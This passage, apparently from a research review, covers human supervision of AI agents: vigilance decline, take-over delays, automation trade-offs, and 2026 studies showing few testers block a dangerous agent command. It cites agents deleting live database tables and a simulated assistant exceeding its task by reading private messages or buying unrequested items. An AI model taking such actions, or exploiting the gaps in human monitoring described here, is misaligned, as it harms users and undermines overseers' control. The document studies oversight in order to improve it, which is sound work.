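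Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. If each of the other agents adds ten seconds to every check, the developer in the example can supervise four agents instead of six.

### Queues and simultaneous failures

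The simple formula assumes that agents need help one at a time, in a convenient order. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that stop and wait for the same person, and notes that a question an agent could have answered itself may delay one that only the person can answer.

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

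If the ten-minute and two-minute figures are averages of times that vary at random, then under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, each of six agents waits an average of nearly three minutes for attention. With four agents, the average wait is about 1.3 minutes, and the formula gives 10 ÷ (2 + 1.3) + 1, or about four. If the developer also takes an average of two minutes to notice that an agent needs help, the result falls to 2.9.

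Failures are harder to handle when they happen together. If a network fault stops all six agents at once, the last one waits ten minutes for the developer. If each agent must be rescued within five minutes of the fault, the developer will reach only two in time. Crandall and colleagues' formula assumes that the robots are independent, which is doubtful for agents that run on the same model and use the same database.

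Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four armed drones. After selecting a drone in trouble, a person took 81.5 seconds on average to send it a solution. Drones that had to queue for attention waited 35 seconds on average. When the person was free but hadn't noticed that a drone needed help, the delay averaged 263.7 seconds. Including the delays lowered the predicted number of drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on their planning software.

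The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This version removed much of the work, but people still failed to notice problems. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them, but people became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are much less certain than the general finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting.

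*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches a more optimistic result. In its mathematical model and simulations, the maximum team size is always at least as large as the simple fan-out figure, and it can depend on the order in which the person serves the robots. Better scheduling shortens queues, but queues were a small part of the delay in the drone experiment, and scheduling doesn't help when nobody knows that an agent is in trouble.

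Queues for human approval grow steeply as supervisors approach full capacity. Besanson (2026) applies a standard queueing formula to these requests in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents. With one supervisor and an average of two minutes per request, the average wait is two minutes when the supervisor is busy half the time, eight minutes at 80% and 18 minutes at 90%. At 80%, about three requests in ten wait more than ten minutes. Besanson argues that oversight fails if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action.

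### Warnings, undo and limits

Designers can lengthen the intervention window by making the machine give advance warning. If the coding agent had to announce the deletion a minute before starting, the developer would have 69 seconds instead of nine, which is enough even with the 35-second halt.

Making an action reversible has a larger effect. If the company keeps a separate backup for a week, the developer has up to a week to restore most of the deleted data. The developer still has to notice the deletion in that time, and any data added since the backup may be lost.

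Limits set beforehand, such as denying an agent permission to delete live database tables, can remove the need to intervene, but a limit that is too broad also blocks useful work.

Besanson combines a limit with human judgement. In one example, the system holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes while a manager decides, and refuses it if the manager doesn't answer in time. A busy manager may therefore delay a legitimate purchase, but a slow response cannot let a bad one through.

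## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, most of the delay came from problems that nobody had noticed. Psychologists have studied this failure to notice since the Second World War, when British radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips as a watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, notes that these observers were extensively trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why they were missing blips.

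### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth reduced the job to watching a blank dial. *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inches instead, and the volunteer had to press a key. In a 20-minute stretch the pointer moved about 1,200 times, including 12 double jumps.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the accuracy of volunteers who watched for two hours fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. This decline is called the vigilance decrement.

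Mackworth also changed the conditions, as Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Volunteers who watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then watched again recovered fully. Another group had to listen for telephone instructions during a two-hour watch. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made these volunteers worse overall, but they improved sharply when it arrived. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but the warning had no effect.

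Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of research since Mackworth's experiments. They report that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decrement Mackworth found, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. They count the call as an interruption, while Shalev describes it as a motivating message. It was both, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the interruption or the motivation helped. The result for urging is clearer, and it suggests that a written reminder to stay alert may not keep a supervisor watching.

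### How large the decline is

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, detection declined only slightly, and nearly all of the decline occurred within about 35 minutes. Detection declined more when the signal required the eyes to move or adjust, as the clock's pointer did, and Teichner attributed this larger decline to tired eyes.

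Teichner harshly criticized the data because most experimenters gave their volunteers little practice and did not properly measure how well they could detect the signal when fresh. Many also reported a single figure for each 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which hides the part of the watch when performance changes fastest. Teichner later found, in an analysis cited by See, that at least half of the final loss in performance occurred within the first 15 minutes.

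These curves also describe groups better than individuals. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out that one person's performance rarely follows the smooth average curve. A manager could not safely conclude that a particular developer is reliable for 15 minutes and then needs a break.

People may also notice a signal but respond to it more slowly. In an experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people each spent two hours watching a simulated air traffic display with 16 targets. Ten times every half-hour, the letters and numbers on the screen changed in a way they had to report. Their responses became significantly slower during the session. When there is little time to intervene, noticing a problem late can do as much harm as missing it.

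### Lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or a lapse

Suppose a developer who has been watching an agent for an hour misses a command aimed at the live database. Their sensitivity may have fallen, or their criterion may have become stricter. Or they may have been thinking about something else and not read the line at all, which psychologists call a lapse.

Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute between these explanations to 1963. Broadbent and Gregory reported that observers became stricter about reporting signals over time without losing sensitivity, although detections did not fall in their study. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a moving clock hand for brief pauses and found that sensitivity fell. Jerison and Pickett suggested the third explanation, that observers keep deciding whether to attend to the display.

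The pace of the task might account for some of the disagreement. Jane Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less. In the 1970s, Parasuraman and Davies concluded from the published experiments that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. An observer needs that kind of memory to notice that one tone is slightly louder than usual, but not to hear a tone within a burst of noise. But in 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority, including many slower tasks and tasks that did not depend on memory.

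Some of that loss may be an artefact of very rare false alarms, as Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016. Suppose an observer catches 90% of signals and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events, then becomes more reluctant to report signals. If hits fall to 80% and sensitivity is unchanged, false alarms should fall to about 0.02%. But with 200 harmless events in each half of the session, the expected number of false alarms is only 0.2 in the first half and 0.04 in the second, so the experimenter will usually record none in either. Only the hits then appear to change, and measured sensitivity (d′) appears to fall by 0.44 although the observer's true sensitivity is the same.

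Thomson and colleagues tested whether the apparent loss of sensitivity was real by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures from a series of words. For one group they included lures, such as creatures without four legs, to provoke more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures alone, the apparent loss disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. Critics objected that the paper ignores much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

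Researchers can separate all three explanations by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people report it at each strength, which gives a psychometric curve. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep, because people confuse strengths they could previously tell apart. A stricter criterion shifts the curve, because people wait for a stronger signal before they respond. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't attending misses even the strongest signal.

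McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared these curves for the first and last parts of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. Gyles and colleagues (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online with 129 people, who judged whether the gap between two markers was larger than a set size. They found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion between the first and last four minutes. The evidence for lost sensitivity was only "anecdotal", a statistical label for weak support. McCarley worked on both studies, so the replication was not fully independent.

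Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using psychometric curves found robust support only for lapses and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate still think researchers should not rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task, and want them to repeat the older comparisons between tasks with methods that avoid the artefact.

The answer affects what would help the developer. Highlighting dangerous commands in red makes them easier to tell from harmless ones but does little for someone who has stopped looking at the screen. A supervisor whose attention lapses can also miss a blatant error, so a designer cannot assume that only subtle errors will get through.

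### Why people stop looking or become reluctant to respond

Part of the stricter criterion may come from learning rather than fatigue. Teichner notes that signals usually come much more often in practice sessions than in the test. Volunteers may therefore start the watch expecting many signals and become less willing to report one as they learn how few there are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this account.

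Hemmerich and colleagues review several competing explanations for lapses. According to overload theories, telling signals from other events is hard work and uses up limited mental resources. According to underload theories, the task is so dull that attention drifts to other thoughts. A third view is that people continually weigh the value of carrying on against the value of doing something else, often without being aware of it.

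Each theory has some supporting evidence. In some experiments the decline is worse when the task is harder, but in others people do better when the task is more varied or demanding. One study found a pronounced decline at both low and high mental load and none in between, though other researchers have not always been able to reproduce this. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate together, in proportions that vary by task. If they are right, giving a bored supervisor more to do may improve monitoring up to a point and then worsen it.

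### When the target is rare

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, apart from any effect of watching for a long time. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues have studied this "low-prevalence effect" in visual search, where a person looks through a series of images for a target, as a baggage screener looks for weapons.

Baddeley and Colquhoun had found a similar pattern in 1969. As Klein and Feltmate describe it, volunteers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The researchers varied the share of such rows from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were rarer, people caught a smaller proportion of them and also made fewer false alarms, as they would with a stricter criterion. The criterion also tightened more during the session when larger discs were rare. Sensitivity did not change over time.

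This reduces the benefit of improving an AI agent while keeping the same supervisor. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmful errors in every 1,000 actions and the supervisor catches 90% of them, so two get through. A better version makes only two errors, but the supervisor now expects fewer and catches 70%, so on average 0.6 get through. The new agent is still safer, but it makes a tenth as many errors while about a third as many get through.

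The catch rates in that example are invented. Even the rarest targets in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment appeared once in every 50 rows, and targets are far rarer in some real watches. Sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting a significant signal, according to See.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people respond to targets more slowly and less accurately when the harmless events between them come faster, even if the proportion of events that are targets stays the same. People also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest briefly between them. An agent's log often scrolls quickly and in bursts, so it is likely to cause both problems.

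### Watching an automated system

The clock volunteers had a single task and no automation to help them. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied volunteers who steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulator while an automated system watched the gauges for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers then had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

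People whose system had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. But when they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, both groups detected failures well. People neglected the gauges when other tasks needed their attention and nothing new made them doubt the automation. Similarly, a developer with other work to do may be most likely to stop checking an agent whose performance is the same every day, even if it regularly makes a few mistakes.

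Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, point out that few experiments on sustained attention resemble real work with several tasks at once. In their two experiments, 123 people spent about 12 minutes looking for targets while doing a driving-based tracking task. Performance declined even in that short time, but when the decline began depended on what the researchers measured and how quickly the targets came. A supervisor who is still doing one part of a job well may therefore already be getting worse at another.

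In their autopilot experiment, Ficarella and colleagues studied the effect of waiting. The 12 volunteers watched altitude, speed, heading and flap position, all of which wavered slightly. When the autopilot made a significant change to one of them, the volunteer had to judge whether the change was correct, meaning that it went in the same direction as the previous significant change. The researchers made short waits common and long ones rare, in proportions that kept volunteers from inferring from a long wait that a change was due.

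Volunteers responded more slowly after longer waits, but their accuracy was about 90% however long they waited. The estimated slowing was roughly a quarter of a second between the shortest wait of 8 seconds and the longest of 92, which would matter little to a developer who needs seven seconds to read a command. But the analysis left out the roughly one in ten trials on which a volunteer gave no response, so it provides little evidence about how waiting affects misses, which would matter more.

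Responses did not slow over the 90 minutes, and may have become slightly faster, although the volunteers blinked more often and for longer. A short break halfway through may have helped. After long waits, their eyes moved less and rested longer on one spot. The researchers used eye movements to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow, and were right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak for an employer to rely on when judging whether a supervisor is ready to step in.

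### How supervising an AI agent differs

Like the clock volunteers, people who supervise AI agents wait for rare problems in a long run of normal events. But the resemblance is loose, so some researchers doubt whether the decrement tells us much about real work. Hancock has argued that experimenters create it by making people keep an artificial watch they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues take the warning seriously but reject the conclusion, because drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance and military monitoring also detect less as time passes.

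Higher stakes may help people stay vigilant. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people reading mammograms, where a miss can leave a cancer untreated, did not lose sensitivity over time. The readers could still have become more reluctant to report what they saw. The wartime radar observers' performance declined even though they also had a great deal at stake.

Expertise helps in some tasks. Teichner cites two studies in which practice considerably reduced the share of missed signals. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people practised for several hundred trials until they could detect a target almost without effort, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. A developer may learn to spot a familiar dangerous command in this way, but they can't practise spotting an unfamiliar error.

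The volunteers also knew exactly what to look for, whereas a developer often has to find a fault that nobody has described in advance. But the clock's double jump had no meaning, while a developer has context. A command to delete tables is surprising in a job that was only supposed to copy them, so it may attract attention that a slightly longer jump would not.

The developer can also scroll back through the log, pause the agent or query the database, whereas a volunteer in the clock experiments who looked away for a second could not go back to check for a missed signal. Being able to check probably makes a large difference. Klein and Feltmate report Broadbent's conclusion from 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay in view. The clock experiments are therefore a better guide to watching an agent live, where a deletion may be over in seconds, than to reviewing its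 work afterwards.

More complicated displays do not always make the decline worse. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all. However, they missed many signals throughout. Steady performance over an afternoon would therefore not be enough to show that a developer was supervising several agents effectively.

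## Simulator experiments on taking back control

The volunteers who watched Mackworth's clock only had to press a key when they saw a signal, but a supervisor who spots a problem may have to take over a machine's job, often while doing something else. Researchers have studied these takeovers extensively in driving simulators, where the car drives itself until it meets a situation it cannot handle. They have also automated small laboratory tasks and simulated nuclear control rooms to different degrees, then watched what people did when something failed.

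### How quickly drivers take over

In a typical driving experiment, the volunteer sits with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, perhaps watching a film. An obstacle appears ahead and a chime tells them to take over. Take-over time is the time from the chime, or from the critical event if there is no chime, to the first deliberate braking, steering or button press. The time budget is the time from the same starting point to the moment the car would hit the obstacle or reach some other limit of its automation, such as a stretch of road without lane markings.

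Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 mean take-over times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

Many of the studies compared two conditions while keeping everything else the same. Averaged across studies, the differences were:

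| Comparison | Difference in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Request to take over instead of no request | −0.58 s |
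| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies.

Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over, so the first row does not mean that extra time makes them less capable. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can respond from how fast they choose to. This distinction may also explain why they found no consistent effect of age, even though older people have slower simple reactions. Similarly, a developer who takes an hour to answer an approval prompt might have answered in a minute if the agent had marked it as urgent.

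The delay from a handheld device seems to be largely physical. Moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing the alert and working out what it means. A driver who is watching a film may also miss a visual alert.

Drivers respond about a second faster the second time they have to take over. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded take-overs came from drivers who had just practised. The published average response times are therefore shorter than they would be for a first, unexpected take-over.

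Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which each factor multiplies the take-over time. It predicts a mean of 2.15 seconds for an urgent take-over by a driver who hears an alert while watching a fixed screen and has no other road users to consider. If the driver is instead holding the device, has traffic to consider and gets only a visual alert, these small disadvantages together nearly double the predicted mean, to about 4.0 seconds.

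### Why the average is a poor safety limit

Take-over times are right-skewed, meaning most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. Suppose ten drivers take 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 3.2 and 8.0 seconds. Their mean is 2.72 seconds. A time budget equal to the mean would be too short for two of the drivers, and a budget of seven seconds would still be too short for one.

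The mean take-over time can also make drivers look safer than they were, because it leaves out anyone who has not responded by the time of the simulated crash and so has no take-over time to record. With a seven-second budget, the experimenters in this example would report a mean of 2.13 seconds for the nine drivers who responded, leaving out the slowest driver, who crashed.

Zhang and colleagues found that in conditions where drivers took longer on average to take back control, their times also varied more, so the mean gives some information about slow drivers. But an accident may depend on a very rare case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

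Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where drivers may respond less urgently because they are in no danger. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) compares the simulator results with 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers. The mean take-over time in the real cars was 1.14 seconds, and the means for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Simulators may therefore exaggerate take-over times, although the drivers and situations also differed. Simulator studies are more reliable for showing which conditions slow drivers down than for predicting how many seconds they will need on the road.

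### How much warning to give

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how long a time budget should be. Experimenters often use seven seconds, but the studies in the review recommend anything from 5 to 15. One reason is that researchers have different goals. A study that aimed for safe and efficient take-overs found ten seconds acceptable, while older drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable time also depends on speed. In one study, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

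A longer warning can do harm if drivers see no reason for it, because they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. In the journal version of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) describe an inverted U in which outcomes improve as the time budget rises above the time the driver needs, then get worse when the budget becomes unnecessarily long. They propose that the car predict each driver's take-over time and add a buffer. For example, if it predicts four seconds and adds three, it issues the request seven seconds before the limit.

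This is more sensible than giving everyone seven seconds, but the prediction is difficult because drivers adjust to the time they have. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues review, the mean take-over time was 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget, 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget and 3.08 seconds with a 15-second budget. A system that used the 2.07-second mean to plan a longer warning would underestimate how long drivers take. The prediction also has to allow for unusually slow responses. The inverted U is only a general shape and doesn't give numbers for where the benefit ends.

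A car cannot give ten seconds' warning of something its sensors detect only five seconds ahead. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers work on longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles instead of concentrating on making drivers respond faster.

### Touching the wheel and driving well

Drivers can get their hands on the wheel before they understand what is happening. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready across situations, perhaps because this part of the response is close to a reflex. They prefer to measure the time until the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. An input that meets this definition could still be the wrong response.

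A short take-over time can be a sign of danger. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues tested drivers with time budgets of five and seven seconds for taking back control. Drivers with the shorter budget took over sooner, after 2.10 seconds on average instead of 2.89, but their decisions and reactions were generally worse. Zhang and colleagues report that several studies found fast but dangerous responses, such as severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a high mental workload.

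Measuring only reaction time can also miss the effects of distraction. In experiments by Zeeb, Wan and their colleagues, drivers typed, read, watched a video, played a game or napped before taking over. The activity made little difference to their reaction times, but those who had watched a video or napped drove worse afterwards.

Drivers also have to regain situation awareness, which can take longer than switching off the automation. Distracted drivers generally switch it off after about three to six seconds on average, but they may be slow to look at parts of the scene that seem less important. According to Liang and colleagues, the drivers in Gold's study had low situation awareness even with the seven-second budget. This suggests that awareness often takes more than seven seconds to recover, but it does not show how much more.

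Similarly, the developer whose agent is moving a database may refuse a command quickly without being ready to finish the move by hand.

### More automation and harder failures

Driving experiments mostly vary the alert, the situation or the distraction, while other experiments vary how much of the job the machine does. In a navigation experiment that Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, an expert system helped people make decisions, and some people had more control over those decisions than others. People who kept part of the decision for themselves stayed more aware and recovered better when the system failed. Sharing the decision seems to keep people from taking in information passively.

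In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber divided a task into four parts, which were monitoring displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked through simulations in which a computer did different combinations of these. The computer helped most when it carried out the chosen action, but only while it worked properly. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Having the computer choose the action lowered workload and was associated with higher situation awareness, so more automation does not always make people less aware.

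In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that more automation went together with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with lower situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

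The meta-analysis measured these relationships with a rank correlation, where +1 means performance improved with every increase in automation and −1 means it worsened every time. The average was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for doing the task by hand after the automation broke down (nine experiments). These figures measure how consistently performance changed with automation, not how much, because the meta-analysis considered only whether each difference was statistically significant.

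The trade-off was strongest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. Among six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second correlation is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and a co-author of the meta-analysis had worked on both.

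### The dispute over professional operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that these results apply to complex work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise.

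In those four experiments, automation did not consistently improve routine performance. More automation helped airline pilots in a full flight simulator, made no significant difference to the performance of air traffic controllers or of military personnel in a study of drone control, and made performance worse in the study of people working outside their expertise. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how well people took over by hand after a failure, and it found no significant effect of automation. The meta-analysis therefore gives little support for the lumberjack effect among professionals, but it contains hardly any tests that could have ruled the effect out.

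In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Eight crews worked through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. During each scenario, a relief valve failed to close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers found no effect of the degree of automation on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

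Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed but the system guiding crews through the procedure kept working. Because that system helps people manage faults, it might well have helped crews manage this one. They argue that a test of the lumberjack effect should have made the guidance itself disappear or give crews a wrong step. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the stuck valve stopped the automated procedure from continuing, so the crews did have to step in. The experiment is therefore relevant to automation that gets stuck, but not to automation that keeps running and takes the wrong actions.

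The two sides also disagree about how situation awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts'. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings may also reflect general knowledge of the plant. They are therefore weak evidence that automation made crews more aware of what was happening at the moment of failure.

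Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more test scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance, which makes a large effect less likely in that simulator. But the lack of surprise remains a problem, because each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios and could expect trouble after the first. Drivers' second take-overs were about one second faster than their first, so repeated failures may also have made an effect harder to detect in the control room.

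The operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation, which favours Wickens's side, and Wickens and colleagues think the researchers gave these reports too little weight. However, the crews' measured performance did not get worse. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation helped crews in normal work but made them perform worse in a failure.

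*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an earlier nuclear plant experiment that did measure both. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during a failure. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated system. In a later exploratory study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, with crews supporting it when something failed. Experts identified 17 occasions when operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

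In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), a reply to Wickens and colleagues, Jamieson and Skraaning again warn designers that the lumberjack effect lacks evidence in complex work. Wickens and colleagues also accept that whether it applies to real work is still an open question. The laboratory experiments give good reason to expect the trade-off when people with a few hours' training do a simple task. The nuclear experiments show that skilled crews don't always suffer from it, at least when they know the procedure and the automation does not mislead them.

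Part of the difficulty is that "more automation" is hard to define outside a laboratory. In another nuclear study, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check how experts had ranked six realistic scenarios by their level of automation. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on which automatic devices they counted and how. They also cite a report for the FAA in which several airlines had abandoned rigid levels of automation because pilots switch on autopilot features in many different combinations. Similarly, a coding agent might edit files freely but need permission to run commands, so a single number is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over.

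### What carries over to AI agents

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is a poor estimate of how long a developer needs to respond to a defect in an agent's code. Drivers know how to brake, and the obstacle is usually in plain view. Every study that Zhang and colleagues included also timed the response from an alert or a critical event. A silent defect produces neither, so days could pass before anyone responds.

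The results about alerts probably apply better to developers supervising agents. A developer typing in another window is like a driver watching a film, and both are more likely to notice a sound than a line of text on a screen. But an agent that plays a sound for every approval prompt would soon bring back the problem of false alarms.

The driving experiments apply more closely to an agent that has left a live system half-changed than to one working on a copy. Tests of how well developers handle a half-changed system should measure both how quickly the developer presses stop and whether the repair works.

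The lumberjack effect is plausible for coding agents because a developer who uses one hands over both choosing actions and carrying them out. Those parts of the job seemed most important for recovery in the laboratory experiments. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke make the related argument that AI systems that advise people often replace the analysis they were meant to support, which may leave the person as a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less.

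The nuclear results are encouraging mainly for agents that follow a procedure their supervisor already knows. The licensed operators had years of relevant training, worked in crews and could compare the automation's progress with a written sequence of steps. A developer who gives an agent a goal and lets it invent the method has no such sequence. The agent may also take a wrong step and carry on, which is the kind of failure Wickens and colleagues wanted the nuclear experiment to include.

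To help developers recover from problems, designers could have the agent investigate a problem and propose several fixes, then let the developer choose. Endsley and Kiris's experiment suggests that this would help the developer stay aware of what is going on. Endsley and Kaber's results suggest that it might not be enough if the agent still carries out every fix. Having the developer carry out some fixes by hand would address that, but would lose some of the agent's speed.

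## Experiments with people checking AI agents

In 2026, several research groups planted errors in AI agents' work and measured how many people found them. The largest experiment tested approval prompts. These should be an easy form of oversight, because the supervisor only has to read the command, understand it and refuse it if it is wrong.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

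Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic has since made the default in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. These testers would therefore have added little protection if they had reviewed commands after the check. They blocked about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with nearly 15% of those it caught. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

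The fall from 17% to 5% looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Tiredness is one possible cause, but another is that someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

The testers had no stake in the code. Wiping a test environment hurts nobody, so some of them may have seen the danger and approved the command anyway. People protecting their own work might do better. The testers' experience is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in its chart.

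Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so their sensitivity is unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse in ordinary work, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, the same share as for dangerous commands, it would be zero, meaning that they could not tell the two apart. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the check, which it designed to block destructive commands and was promoting. The comparison between people and the check is therefore weaker evidence than the finding that few testers refused.

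People may not realise how little they check. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of software practitioners said they paid close attention to permission requests in their own work. They may well be more careful there than the testers were, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the testers' 13.6% refusal rate.

### When bad requests are common

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

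The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. How often they blocked an action that went too far varied greatly by action. About 79% stopped the assistant from posting publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Some may have welcomed the call, which Yan counted as a failure because nobody had asked for it.

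Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could take each kind freely, had to ask first or could never take it. The share of unwanted actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about.

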